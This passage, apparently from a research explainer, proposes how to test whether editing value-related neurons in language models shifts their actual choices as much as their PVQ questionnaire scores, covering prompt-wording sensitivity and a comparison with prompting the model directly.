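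A researcher could test this directly with the same questions. Each value appears as an option in 6,000 of them, and none of the studies discussed here used them to select neurons. The researcher would edit the neurons for each value in turn and record the change in the model's PVQ score for that value and the change in how often the model chooses that value's action. If the values with the largest changes in PVQ score also had the largest changes in choices, the questionnaire would be a useful guide to the effect of an edit.

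The researcher should report the choices for all ten values. A model that chooses power more often must choose something else less often, so fewer choices of benevolence wouldn't by themselves show that the edit had reduced benevolence. The researcher would also need to test several versions of the prompt, especially for the PVQ, because Huang and colleagues found that PVQ scores varied by 9.3% across five wordings, compared with 2.5% for choices.

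It would also help to compare editing neurons with telling the model what to do. When Huang and colleagues asked four of the models to pick the action that best fitted a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when asked to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. The largest drop was 6.6 points, for Gemini on achievement. If editing a value's neurons raised the share of choices that fit the value only from 25% to 30%, the neurons would affect the model's choices, but far less than one sentence in the prompt does.
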